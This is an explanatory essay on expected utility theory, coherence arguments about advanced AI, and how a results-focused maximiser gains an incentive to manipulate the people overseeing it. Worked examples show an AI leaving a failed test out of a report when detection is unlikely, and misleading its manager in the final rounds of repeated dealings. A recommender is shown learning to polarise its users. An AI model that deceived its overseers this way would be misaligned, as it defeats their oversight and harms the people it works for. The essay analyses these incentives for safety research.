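# Expected utility maximisation as a model of advanced AI, and why it makes manipulating people attractive

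## What expected utility maximisation is

Expected utility maximisation is a rule for choosing between actions when their outcomes are uncertain. An agent that follows it lists the possible outcomes of each available action, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Economists use the rule to model buyers and investors, and many philosophers regard it as the standard of rational choice. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, use it to reason about systems more capable than today's. Much of their theoretical concern about manipulation starts from this model. The people who can correct an AI or switch it off are part of the world it acts on, so an action that changes their minds can have the highest total. How much weight that concern deserves depends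 on the details of the rule, especially what it leaves unspecified.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is a way things might turn out, in as much detail as the agent cares about. Few actions guarantee a single outcome. Most give the agent a lottery, which in decision theory means any probability distribution over outcomes, whether or not anyone sells tickets. The agent's preferences rank these lotteries: it prefers one to another, or it is indifferent between them. A utility function u puts a number on each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an action a is then

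EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) · u(o)

where p(o|a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She assigns utility 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, she ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella gives her 4 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

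So the gaps between outcomes matter as well as their order. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 how to measure the gaps from preferences alone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates his method with holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two. If you become indifferent when the chance of Cardiff rises to 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff express this, and so do 1, 4 and 5, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

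Utility in this sense represents an agent's preferences, which need not be for pleasure or money. If someone would rather give her savings away than spend them, giving scores higher on her utility function. Utility also need not rise in proportion to wealth. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 while a pauper cannot, because each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has plenty.

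### The four axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern explained why an agent should rank lotteries by their average utility rather than, say, their worst case. They started from preferences and asked which ones fit this rule. They found four conditions, each plausible at first sight but open to a counterexample.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Jane, an electrician, has never thought about becoming a singer or an astronaut, and she prefers neither career to the other. If she were indifferent, a slight improvement to either career would make her prefer it. But she still has no preference when singing comes with a $100 bonus, so her preferences are incomplete.

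Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a machine with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000 and only turns up. Each step adds an electric shock too small to notice and earns him $10,000. He prefers each setting to the one before, but at 1,000 he is in agony and would give up all $10 million to be back at 0. His preferences are circular, which exposes him to a money pump, a series of trades that each seem good to him but together leave him worse off.

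Continuity requires that, given a bad, a middling and a good option, some gamble between the bad and the good is exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. A person who would refuse to take any risk of death, however small, to gain $10 breaks this axiom. Many people say they feel this way, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

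The last axiom, independence, has been the most disputed. If an agent prefers lottery A to lottery B, it must also prefer a mix of A and a third lottery C to a mix of B and C in the same proportions. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate this axiom. In the version below, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
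|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery B | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery C | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery D | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose B over A, since a slightly larger prize hardly justifies the risk of leaving with nothing. Many choose C over D, since they will probably leave with nothing either way. But A and B differ only in the first two columns, where A matches C and B matches D. No utility function can produce both choices, because preferring B to A requires 0.34 u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and preferring C to D requires the reverse.

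Decision theorists disagree about what to make of this. Some, including the statistician Leonard Savage, concluded that the choosers are irrational. Others have built theories with a weaker axiom. Still others redescribe the prizes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as a different and worse outcome than merely winning nothing. That restores consistency, but it has a drawback, discussed below.

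Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

To build the utility function, the proof assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By continuity, every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility, as with Bangkok. By independence, swapping each outcome in a lottery for its matching gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. After all the swaps, only the best and the worst outcomes remain, so the agent prefers whichever lottery gives the larger chance of the best. That chance is the lottery's expected utility. The averaging therefore follows from the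 axioms, without an extra assumption about how to handle risk.

The lotteries in this theorem come with given probabilities, as in roulette. In Savage's 1954 version, the agent chooses between acts whose results depend on the state of the world, without being given the odds. Someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on sunshine presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy a longer list of axioms, those preferences determine a single probability function as well as a utility function. The p in the formula is then the agent's own degree of belief, which may be wrong.

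### Representation, computation and rationality

Three claims about an agent are easy to confuse. The first is that its choices can be *represented* as maximising expected utility, meaning that some utility function and some probabilities fit them. The second is that the agent *computes* expected utilities, multiplying and adding internal numbers for probability and value. The third is that it *ought* to maximise expected utility. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces philosophers' interest in the subject to two different questions, how one ought to act and what actions reveal about the actor's mind, which may help explain why people confuse the claims.

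The theorems show only that choices that meet their conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility, not how an agent makes those choices. A machine that follows a table listing the right move for every situation may choose exactly as a maximiser would, even though the table contains no utilities. Conversely, a program can multiply probabilities by utilities but, because of arithmetic errors, make choices that fit no recognisable utility function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have also argued that the same choices fit both a maximiser with orderly beliefs and a non-maximiser with disorderly ones, so the choices alone cannot show which kind of agent made them. Economists commonly treat utilities as just a summary of choices, while most philosophers of decision theory, according to Thoma in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of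 Decision Theory*, take them to be mental states that explain the choices.

The difference matters in practice for AI, because someone who knows which utility function to use needs only the representation to predict a system's behaviour, while an engineer who hopes to find the system's goal inside it and edit it needs the stronger claim about computation.

Whether agents ought to maximise expected utility is a further question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, that is, of fitting means to ends. One argument for it appeals to the long run: over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average gain is almost certain to be close to the expected value. But people make some decisions, such as choosing a career, only once or twice. The other main argument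 is that the axioms are themselves requirements of reason, and Jane and Allais's choosers are difficult cases for it. Even a proof that agents ought to maximise expected utility would not show that any particular AI does.

### What utility attaches to

The four axioms constrain how an agent's preferences relate to each other, but not what those preferences are about. For example, the utility of an AI that runs a warehouse might depend only on an end state, such as the stock on the shelves in December. It might instead depend on the whole history of the year, including how the stock got there, or on the AI's own acts, such as whether it told its suppliers the truth. An objective is consequentialist if it scores only how things turn out, regardless of how the agent brought them about. The axioms allow such an objective but do not require it.

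Whether a series of choices is rational depends on what the person choosing cares about, as an example in Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* shows. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap his onion pizza for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for mushroom, another to swap mushroom back for pineapple, and so on. If he cares about which pizza he eats, he is wasting his money, but if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, his choices are perfectly rational.

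The trick works for any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that, whatever an agent has done, some utility function ranks exactly that history above every other. Redescribing Allais's prizes creates the same problem, because if any difference between outcomes may count, no choice ever violates the theory. The philosopher John Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only where the difference would justify preferring one of them, but this adds a judgement about good reasons that is not in the axioms. Calling an AI an expected utility maximiser therefore predicts very little until one adds an assumption about what its utility function measures.

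A designer can use the same freedom to choose a utility function that assigns lower utility to outcomes in which the agent lies, and the agent can still satisfy all four axioms. An absolute ban on lying is harder to fit to the axioms, because almost any act carries some small chance of breaking it.

### Principals and manipulation

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI acts and who may correct it, retrain it or shut it down, such as the company that built it or a customer who has set it a task. In Savage's framework, the states of the world are things the agent cannot affect. An AI can usually affect a principal's opinion of it, so that opinion belongs among the outcomes of the AI's actions, and p(o|a) already accounts for any effect an action has on the principal's mind.

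Manipulation is influence, typically covert, on a principal's beliefs, preferences or decisions that serves the AI's objective and bypasses the principal's own judgement. Philosophers have not settled on one definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed definitions by four elements: the system's incentive to influence people, its intent to do so, covertness and harm.

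Manipulation differs from honest persuasion mainly in being covert. According to Carroll and colleagues, a person who knows that someone is trying to influence her, and meaningfully assents, is open to persuasion. If she knows and does not assent, the influence is coercion. Suppose an AI wants a reviewer to approve its plan. It persuades her if it sets out the evidence, including the test that went badly, but manipulates her if it leaves that test out or holds the request back until late on a Friday because she reads less carefully then. Manipulation need not involve saying anything false. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by telling him about real recent crashes. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the deceiver tries to create a belief he thinks is false.

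The definition leaves out harm because people disagree about which influences are harmful. For example, a form that registers people as organ donors unless they object works through inertia rather than reasons, but many people would call the result good.

Intent is harder to identify. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an influence if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that influence serves some objective. A recommender system that happens to make a manipulative suggestion while trying things at random has no such intent. An agent that literally computes expected utilities, and picks an action because of its effect on the reviewer's decision, clearly does. It is much harder to tell whether a trained neural network has intent if it only behaves as if it maximised expected utility, and researchers have no agreed way to decide.

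## Why advanced AI is expected to maximise expected utility, and whether the argument holds

The main reason to expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility is that doing anything else looks costly. Researchers call this the coherence argument:

1. If an agent's preferences break any of the four axioms, someone can exploit it with a money pump, leaving it worse off by its own standards.
2. Advanced AI will avoid being exploited in this way.
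3. So the preferences of advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it will act as if it maximised expected utility.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He wrote that a system can represent its preferences by an expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he describes many different theorems as pointing to a single mathematical structure. The conclusion is only about how an AI's choices can be represented.

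### How a money pump works

Suppose a company's AI books the venue for an annual conference. It prefers Lisbon to Oslo for the weather, Oslo to Prague for the quiet, and Prague to Lisbon for the shorter flights, and it would pay $100 to swap a booking in one city for a booking in a city it prefers. It starts with a booking in Lisbon. A broker offers to swap this for Prague for a $100 fee, and the AI accepts. The broker then offers Oslo for $100, and after that Lisbon for another $100. The AI now has the booking it started with and $300 less, and the broker can repeat the same three swaps. An AI that ranked the three cities in a single order would have refused at least one of them.

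The scheme works only if the AI considers each trade without looking ahead to the next. As *a confusion about preference orderings* points out, an agent that plans even slightly ahead need not follow each preference separately, since it may accept a worse position on the way to a better one. An AI that saw all three trades coming could turn down the first. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore designed more elaborate money pumps for agents that know in advance every trade they will face.

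Violating independence can also lose an agent money. One of Allais's choosers, for example, prefers lottery C (33 tickets in a hundred win $2,500) to lottery D (34 tickets win $2,400), but would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. She owns D and pays a dealer $1 to swap it for C. The dealer draws a ticket and tells her only whether its number is above 34. If it is, she wins nothing. Otherwise, she has a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, and she pays another $1 to exchange that for a certain $2,400. She ends up with what D would have paid her, minus $1 in the first case and $2 in the second.

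She could escape by resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and keeping to it. Having decided that she wants C, she would refuse the second trade. But this would mean acting against her preference at that moment, and philosophers disagree about whether that is rational. If it is rational, this pump gives her no reason to change her preferences. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, an agent that doesn't satisfy the independence axiom can still rank every lottery and choose consistently, but it need not rank them by their average utility.

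### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems that many writers on AI safety have cited as guaranteeing the first premise, and found that none does. Exploitation does not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. The "Dutch book" theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

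The complete class theorem comes closest. It concerns policies, which are rules for choosing an action based on what the agent observes. A policy is dominated if another does better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

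That leaves the money pumps, and nobody has found one for continuity. The philosopher Adam Bales, who examined the coherence argument in 2023, describes the nearest substitute. An agent that refuses to accept any risk of some disaster will pay a penny to avoid either a 10% chance of it or a one-in-a-billion chance. This may be foolish, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the disaster might have happened if the agent hadn't paid.

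Maximising expected utility does not always prevent avoidable losses either. *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* and *Savage Without Monotonicity*, both from 2026, show that under Savage's axioms an act can tie with another that is better in every possible state. For example, Savage's theory permits a draw from all the positive whole numbers in which each number has probability zero. One act pays nothing, and another pays a bonus worth 1/n when the number n comes up, so the second is better whichever number is drawn. But the number will exceed a million with probability one, so the expected bonus is less than a millionth, and the same reasoning puts it below any other positive amount. Expected utility therefore treats the two acts as equally good. The example needs infinitely many possibilities, which limits its bearing on real machines.

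### Incomplete preferences

Completeness is the most important axiom here. If an agent's preferences are incomplete, no utility function represents them, and Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for incomplete preferences in 1997. Jane, the electrician, has no preference between becoming a singer and becoming an astronaut, and a $100 bonus for singing does not change that. If she holds an offer to sing with the bonus, she might swap it for a place as an astronaut, and then swap that for an offer to sing without the bonus, which would leave her $100 worse off.

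But her preferences don't require her to make either swap. Thornley proposes that agents like her never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Jane has turned down singing with the bonus, so she will refuse to sing without it and will go into space instead. She loses nothing by following this rule, because she never preferred singing to going into space.

Thornley proves that the rule can never force an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbids option B because the agent earlier turned down something better, A, and the only alternative left is C, which the agent likes even less than B. Then both remaining options are worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A when it could.

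The researcher John Wentworth had suggested a different rule, that an agent with incomplete preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This also defeats Chang's pump, but it fails if Jane starts with the offer to sing without the bonus and can get the bonus only by first swapping to the astronaut job. She would refuse that swap, because she doesn't strictly prefer the astronaut job, and miss out on the $100.

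Gustafsson replies that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on the past. He calls this principle Decision-Tree Separability. When Jane considers the second swap, the bonus is already gone, so accepting cannot be irrational. But making both swaps is plainly irrational, so the first must be the mistake. Gustafsson infers that Jane is rationally required to keep the bonus whenever giving it up would lead to such a choice, and he uses this requirement to build a pump that she cannot avoid, given her preferences.

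Rationality may require an agent to ignore options it has turned down, but the coherence argument depends on the prediction that advanced AI will actually do so. As Thornley says, that is easy to doubt. A computer system can keep a record of past offers, and consulting the record protects it from exploitation without any loss.

Another defender objected, in the discussion under Thornley's post, that an AI could break the axioms in some trivial case that never comes up and still behave like a maximiser wherever it matters. Thornley replied that he was disputing the weaker claim that every agent that is not a maximiser will choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He said that even this claim has no proof. The defender also asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. This is a fair request, and POST, a proposal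 to design AI that has no preference between futures in which it is shut down at different times, is an attempt to meet it.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The second premise looks safer, because developers put enormous effort into making AI competent, and a system that gives its money away is not competent. Bales doubts that this effort would remove every weakness. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no director's own preferences are circular. If the three directors of a board rank three plans in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting because nobody exploits their circular preferences, or because the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

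An AI might be in a similar position. To money-pump it, someone would have to know its preferences and control the goods it wants. Most real exploitation works differently. Fraudsters, for example, rely on false information, which can also fool a perfect expected utility maximiser.

Making preferences coherent also has disadvantages. An agent with a detailed picture of the world can't feasibly calculate expected utilities exactly, and effort it spends on making its preferences consistent can't go towards, say, learning about finance. Bales adds a less obvious disadvantage. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its own successor. To break the circle, it must remove one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it might pay to swap C for A, and its designer would see this as paying for a worse outcome. Bales concludes that development may push AI closer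 to maximising expected utility, mainly in situations it meets often, but probably not all the way.

Some defenders of the coherence argument claim little more than this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats coherence as a pressure on AI systems. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, expect the pressure to come from the market, because coherent and stable choices make AI more valuable. Such pressure would remove costly circles like the conference AI's, but it is much less clear why it would fill gaps like Jane's once a simple rule has made them harmless.

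### The triviality objection

Suppose advanced AI does satisfy all four axioms. That alone would tell us nothing about how it behaves, because some utility function fits any behaviour. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to write one down. Take any policy at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

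The policy earns 1 at every step, and no other policy can do better. A robot that only twitches is therefore a perfect maximiser under this construction. Nobody can pump money out of it either, because it has no preferences about anything a trade could take away.

Shah also considers an AI that knows exactly what each action will lead to. It never has to choose between lotteries, so the axioms require only that it rank outcomes without going in circles. It would be odd if the danger of advanced AI followed from that requirement. The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes the related point that an agent that takes some of its actions at random can be a very simple program, but only an enormously complicated utility function would fit everything it does.

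The objection also affects the first premise. The conference AI, like the restaurant customer who keeps paying to change his pizza, has wasted its money only if it does not value the swapping itself. If utility can depend on whole histories, no series of trades proves that an agent has been exploited. Trades can exploit an agent whose utility depends only on results such as venues and money, but someone still has to show that advanced AI will care only about such results.

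Defenders answer that training does this. Developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and they increasingly reward results that a computer can check, such as whether a program works. A model that kept returning to where it started would score badly, so training would remove the habit. Training on long tasks should therefore favour systems that have preferences over outcomes and plan to achieve them.

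This is a good argument, and Shah accepts that people would hardly choose to build a robot that only twitches. But he argues that it now rests on facts about engineers rather than on a theorem. Those facts can vary, and developers can also reward how a system reaches a result. A system may also learn aims that differ from the reward its developers chose. The case for expecting advanced AI to pursue distant results therefore depends on the evidence about how developers train it and what it learns.

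### What researchers have measured in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the choices of existing models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because models often favour whichever comes first.

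They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. With no gap the model picks x half the time, and with a gap as large as the combined spread it picks x about 84% of the time.

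Larger models fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes showed circular preferences, compared with the 25% expected from coin-flipping. As models grew, the utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its prizes, even when the model had to estimate the odds itself, as with an election. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

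The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that this does not show that models actively resist such changes.

These results are striking for transitivity, but they provide little evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues took more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, yet a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express a gap. As *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains, a model that is indifferent and has no bias towards either label should give each label half the probability. A model with a gap might do the same. Slightly improving one option, as in Jane's test, would distinguish the two models.

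Later work has also questioned how well a single ranking fits. If a model has a single ranking with equal noise on every outcome, and it picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this condition in every combination of model and dataset it tested, and concluded that no single ranking with uniform noise could explain them. *Utility Engineering* let the noise differ between outcomes, so this result does not directly refute it. For example, if z is much noisier than x and y, a model with a single ranking can pick x over y almost every time but x over z only slightly more than half the time.

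*Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a more demanding test. It arranged outcomes in 100 ladders of seven steps and compared the steps with other statements. A coherent model should favour an outcome more often the higher it is on its ladder. Across 16 model configurations, models tended to favour higher steps more often, but not consistently from one step to the next, and their answers contradicted the order they had given when comparing the steps with one another. Simple paired choices can miss this kind of inconsistency.

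Moral dilemmas produced mixed results too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of dilemmas each, varying how serious the cases were and their order. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The model followed that ranking decisively, choosing the same way at least nine times in ten, in only 8 of those sets. GPT-5.2 did best, fitting a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and accounting for 6 of the 8 decisive ones.

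Even a model with consistent preferences may not act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven recent models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average. Yet the paper's title reports a "utility-behavior gap" in these models. If that gap is general, a model's answers about which outcomes it prefers are a poor guide to which outcomes it will work to bring about, and any incentive to manipulate people depends on what it will work to bring about.

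## How maximising turns into an incentive to manipulate

Suppose that an AI does maximise expected utility, and that its utility depends on results in the world. It can then have a reason to manipulate the people who oversee it even if it places no value on deceiving them. The reasoning takes four steps:

1. A principal's decision affects how things turn out.
2. The AI's actions affect that decision.
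3. The AI's objective is consequentialist, so it scores how things turn out and ignores how they came about.
4. The AI therefore gains by moving the decision towards whatever scores best, and if a dishonest method does this most reliably, a maximiser will use it.

### The manager and the report

An AI has drawn up a plan for a company and needs its manager's approval. By the AI's utility function, the plan is worth 100 if she approves it. If she vetoes it, the company will fall back on an older plan worth 40. The AI can write an honest report that includes a test that went badly, in which case she will approve with probability 0.6. The expected utility of honesty is

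0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76

The AI can also leave the bad test out. This misleading report always wins approval unless the manager detects the omission, which happens with probability d and leaves the AI with 0. The expected utility of misleading her is

(1 − d) × 100 + d × 0 = 100(1 − d)

At d = 0.1 this comes to 90, which is more than 76, so a maximiser misleads her. The two reports have the same expected utility when 100(1 − d) = 76, so it does so whenever d is below 0.24.

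More generally, if approval is worth A, the fallback is worth F and an honest report wins approval with probability p, misleading pays when

d < (1 − p) × (A − F) / A

The first factor is the chance that the manager will veto the plan if the AI is honest, and the second is the share of the plan's value that a veto would remove. The AI therefore gains most from misleading the manager when she is likely to say no and her saying no would make a big difference. This is a problem because those are the cases for which companies want a manager.

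The calculation gives the AI an incentive to win approval, and manipulation is one way to do that. The AI has no preference for dishonesty itself. If it could raise the honest report's chance of approval above five in six, perhaps by fixing the fault that the test revealed, honesty would be worth more than 90 and the AI would choose it.

### What the result depends on

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one matters. All the rows below keep d at 0.1 except the last.

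| Change to the example | Honest report | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 90 |
| The fallback is also worth 100 | 100 | 90 |
| The manager ignores the report and relies on an outside audit | 76 | 68.4 |
| Misleading her lowers the AI's utility by 20 | 76 | 70 |
| Detection has probability 0.3 | 76 | 70 |

In the second row, the AI has no stake in the manager's decision, so misleading her only adds risk. Several theorems address how many goals give an AI such a stake. In the third row, the AI has a stake but no influence. The manager approves with probability 0.6 whatever the report says, and a misleading report still has a one in ten chance of ending in 0. Ignoring everything the AI writes protects the manager from manipulation, but she also loses whatever is useful in it.

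In the fourth row, the objective is no longer consequentialist. A penalty on misleading reports is enough if it is above 14 when d = 0.1, or above 24 however unlikely detection is. But someone has to define "misleading", and the AI then has a reason to look for a report that has the same effect on the manager without meeting the definition.

In the last row, misleading the manager has a lower expected utility than honesty, even though the AI's motives are unchanged. Harsher consequences could have the same effect, although at d = 0.1 the outcome after detection would have to be worse than −140. Repeated dealings can provide part of that penalty. If the AI will submit several such plans in a row, and loses all the later ones if it is detected, it will report honestly until two plans are left and then mislead the manager about both. With two or more plans still to come after the current one,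 it would lose too much if detected. With one to come, honesty now is worth 76 + 90 = 166 and misleading is worth 0.9 × (100 + 90) = 171. The manager could therefore learn nothing about the last two reports from this AI's long record of honest ones.

The example also assumes that the AI can predict how its report will affect the manager. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) contrasts two systems. A self-driving car has a model of streets, signs and pedestrians that its engineers mostly designed, and the model can't express any action that would manipulate humanity. An imagined corporate AI talks to all of a corporation's customers and learns from them how people influence one another. The corporation's chief executive can't follow what the AI has learned, so he tells it to maximise profits. The AI could then work out how to promote policies that favour the corporation. Language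 models are much closer to the second system, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

The example also assumes that the AI is certain what its plan is worth and that it always chooses the option with the highest value. If the AI took a veto as evidence that the plan was bad, misleading the manager would throw away information it could use. If it accepted any option worth at least 70, it might send either report.

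### Causal influence diagrams

In the example, the numbers settle what the AI will do. Engineers rarely have such numbers, but they often know which things affect which, and this is enough to tell where an incentive could arise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out how to do this with causal influence diagrams, which consist of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. There are three types of node:

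- A decision node, drawn as a square, is the agent's choice.
- A structure node, drawn as a circle, is any other relevant variable, such as a principal's opinion.
- A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is something the agent is trying to maximise. No arrows leave it.

An arrow into a structure node or a utility node means one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses.

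In the manager's case, the report is the decision node. Arrows run from the report to two other nodes, the manager's decision and whether she detects an omission, and from each of those to the AI's utility. Another arrow runs from detection to her decision, because she vetoes the plan if she finds that the AI has misled her.

An instrumental control incentive on a variable X means, roughly, that the agent's effect on X makes a difference to its utility. To make this exact, take an agent that is following an optimal policy in situation s, and let Xₐ be the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen some other action a. Now imagine that X takes this value while the agent's actual choice keeps all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some a gives

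E(U with X set to Xₐ | s) ≠ E(U | s)

At d = 0.1, the AI's optimal choice is the misleading report, with an expected utility of 90. If the manager instead made the decision an honest report would have produced, but the AI still ran the one in ten risk of detection, its expected utility would be 0.9 × 76 = 68.4. Because the two values differ, the AI has an instrumental control incentive on her decision.

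The AI also has an instrumental control incentive at d = 0.3, although it then reports honestly and expects 76. A misleading report would have won approval with probability 0.7. If the AI could have had the same chance of approval without misleading anyone, it would have expected 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82 rather than 76. An AI with an instrumental control incentive can therefore gain from influencing the manager's decision, but it may do so honestly or dishonestly.

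The definition covers only variables that the agent can affect. Older definitions asked whether an agent would benefit from setting a variable if it could. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, by that standard, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

The main result is that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to utility, which can be checked without any numbers. If there is no such path, either the decision can't change X or X can't change utility, so replacing X with Xₐ makes no difference to utility. To prove that such a path is enough, Carey and colleagues construct a case in which the incentive exists. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the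 one before it, and all variables off the path stay at 0. Utility then equals the agent's choice, so the best choice is 1. But if X took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, utility would fall to 0.

The incentive therefore can't exist without a path, but a path only shows that some set of numbers would create it. When the fallback is worth 100, for instance, the diagram can look the same as before, but the AI no longer gains anything by influencing the manager's decision. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and that it requires knowing what causes what. The method is most useful for showing that a design doesn't create the incentive, or for finding the arrow that a designer would have to remove.

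### A recommender that changes its users

The standard example is a system that chooses posts for a social media user and tries to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They may also change the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on later, so the system may get more clicks by changing her opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, which would give the system a reason to show posts that stir up strong feelings. The system has no incentive to change the opinions she held at the start, because it can't affect those.

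According to Carey and colleagues, the incentive exists only if posts influence opinions and opinions influence the system's objective. Designers can do little about the first condition, so proposals for removing the incentive focus on the second.

A system that follows such an incentive may show people things they dislike. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers also assumed, loosely based on studies of real users, that showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own. They then trained the recommender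 by reinforcement learning to get clicks.

With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it collected clicks from these users, who had by then moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise centrists, so it recommended what they already liked.

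The researchers built the polarising rule into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that real users respond this way. It does show that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover how to get more clicks by changing users' opinions, without anyone pointing out that strategy. The polarising strategy got only about as many clicks as a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Yet the recommender learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers retrained it. A maximiser has no reason to pass up even a small gain when its utility function doesn't include the harm to users.

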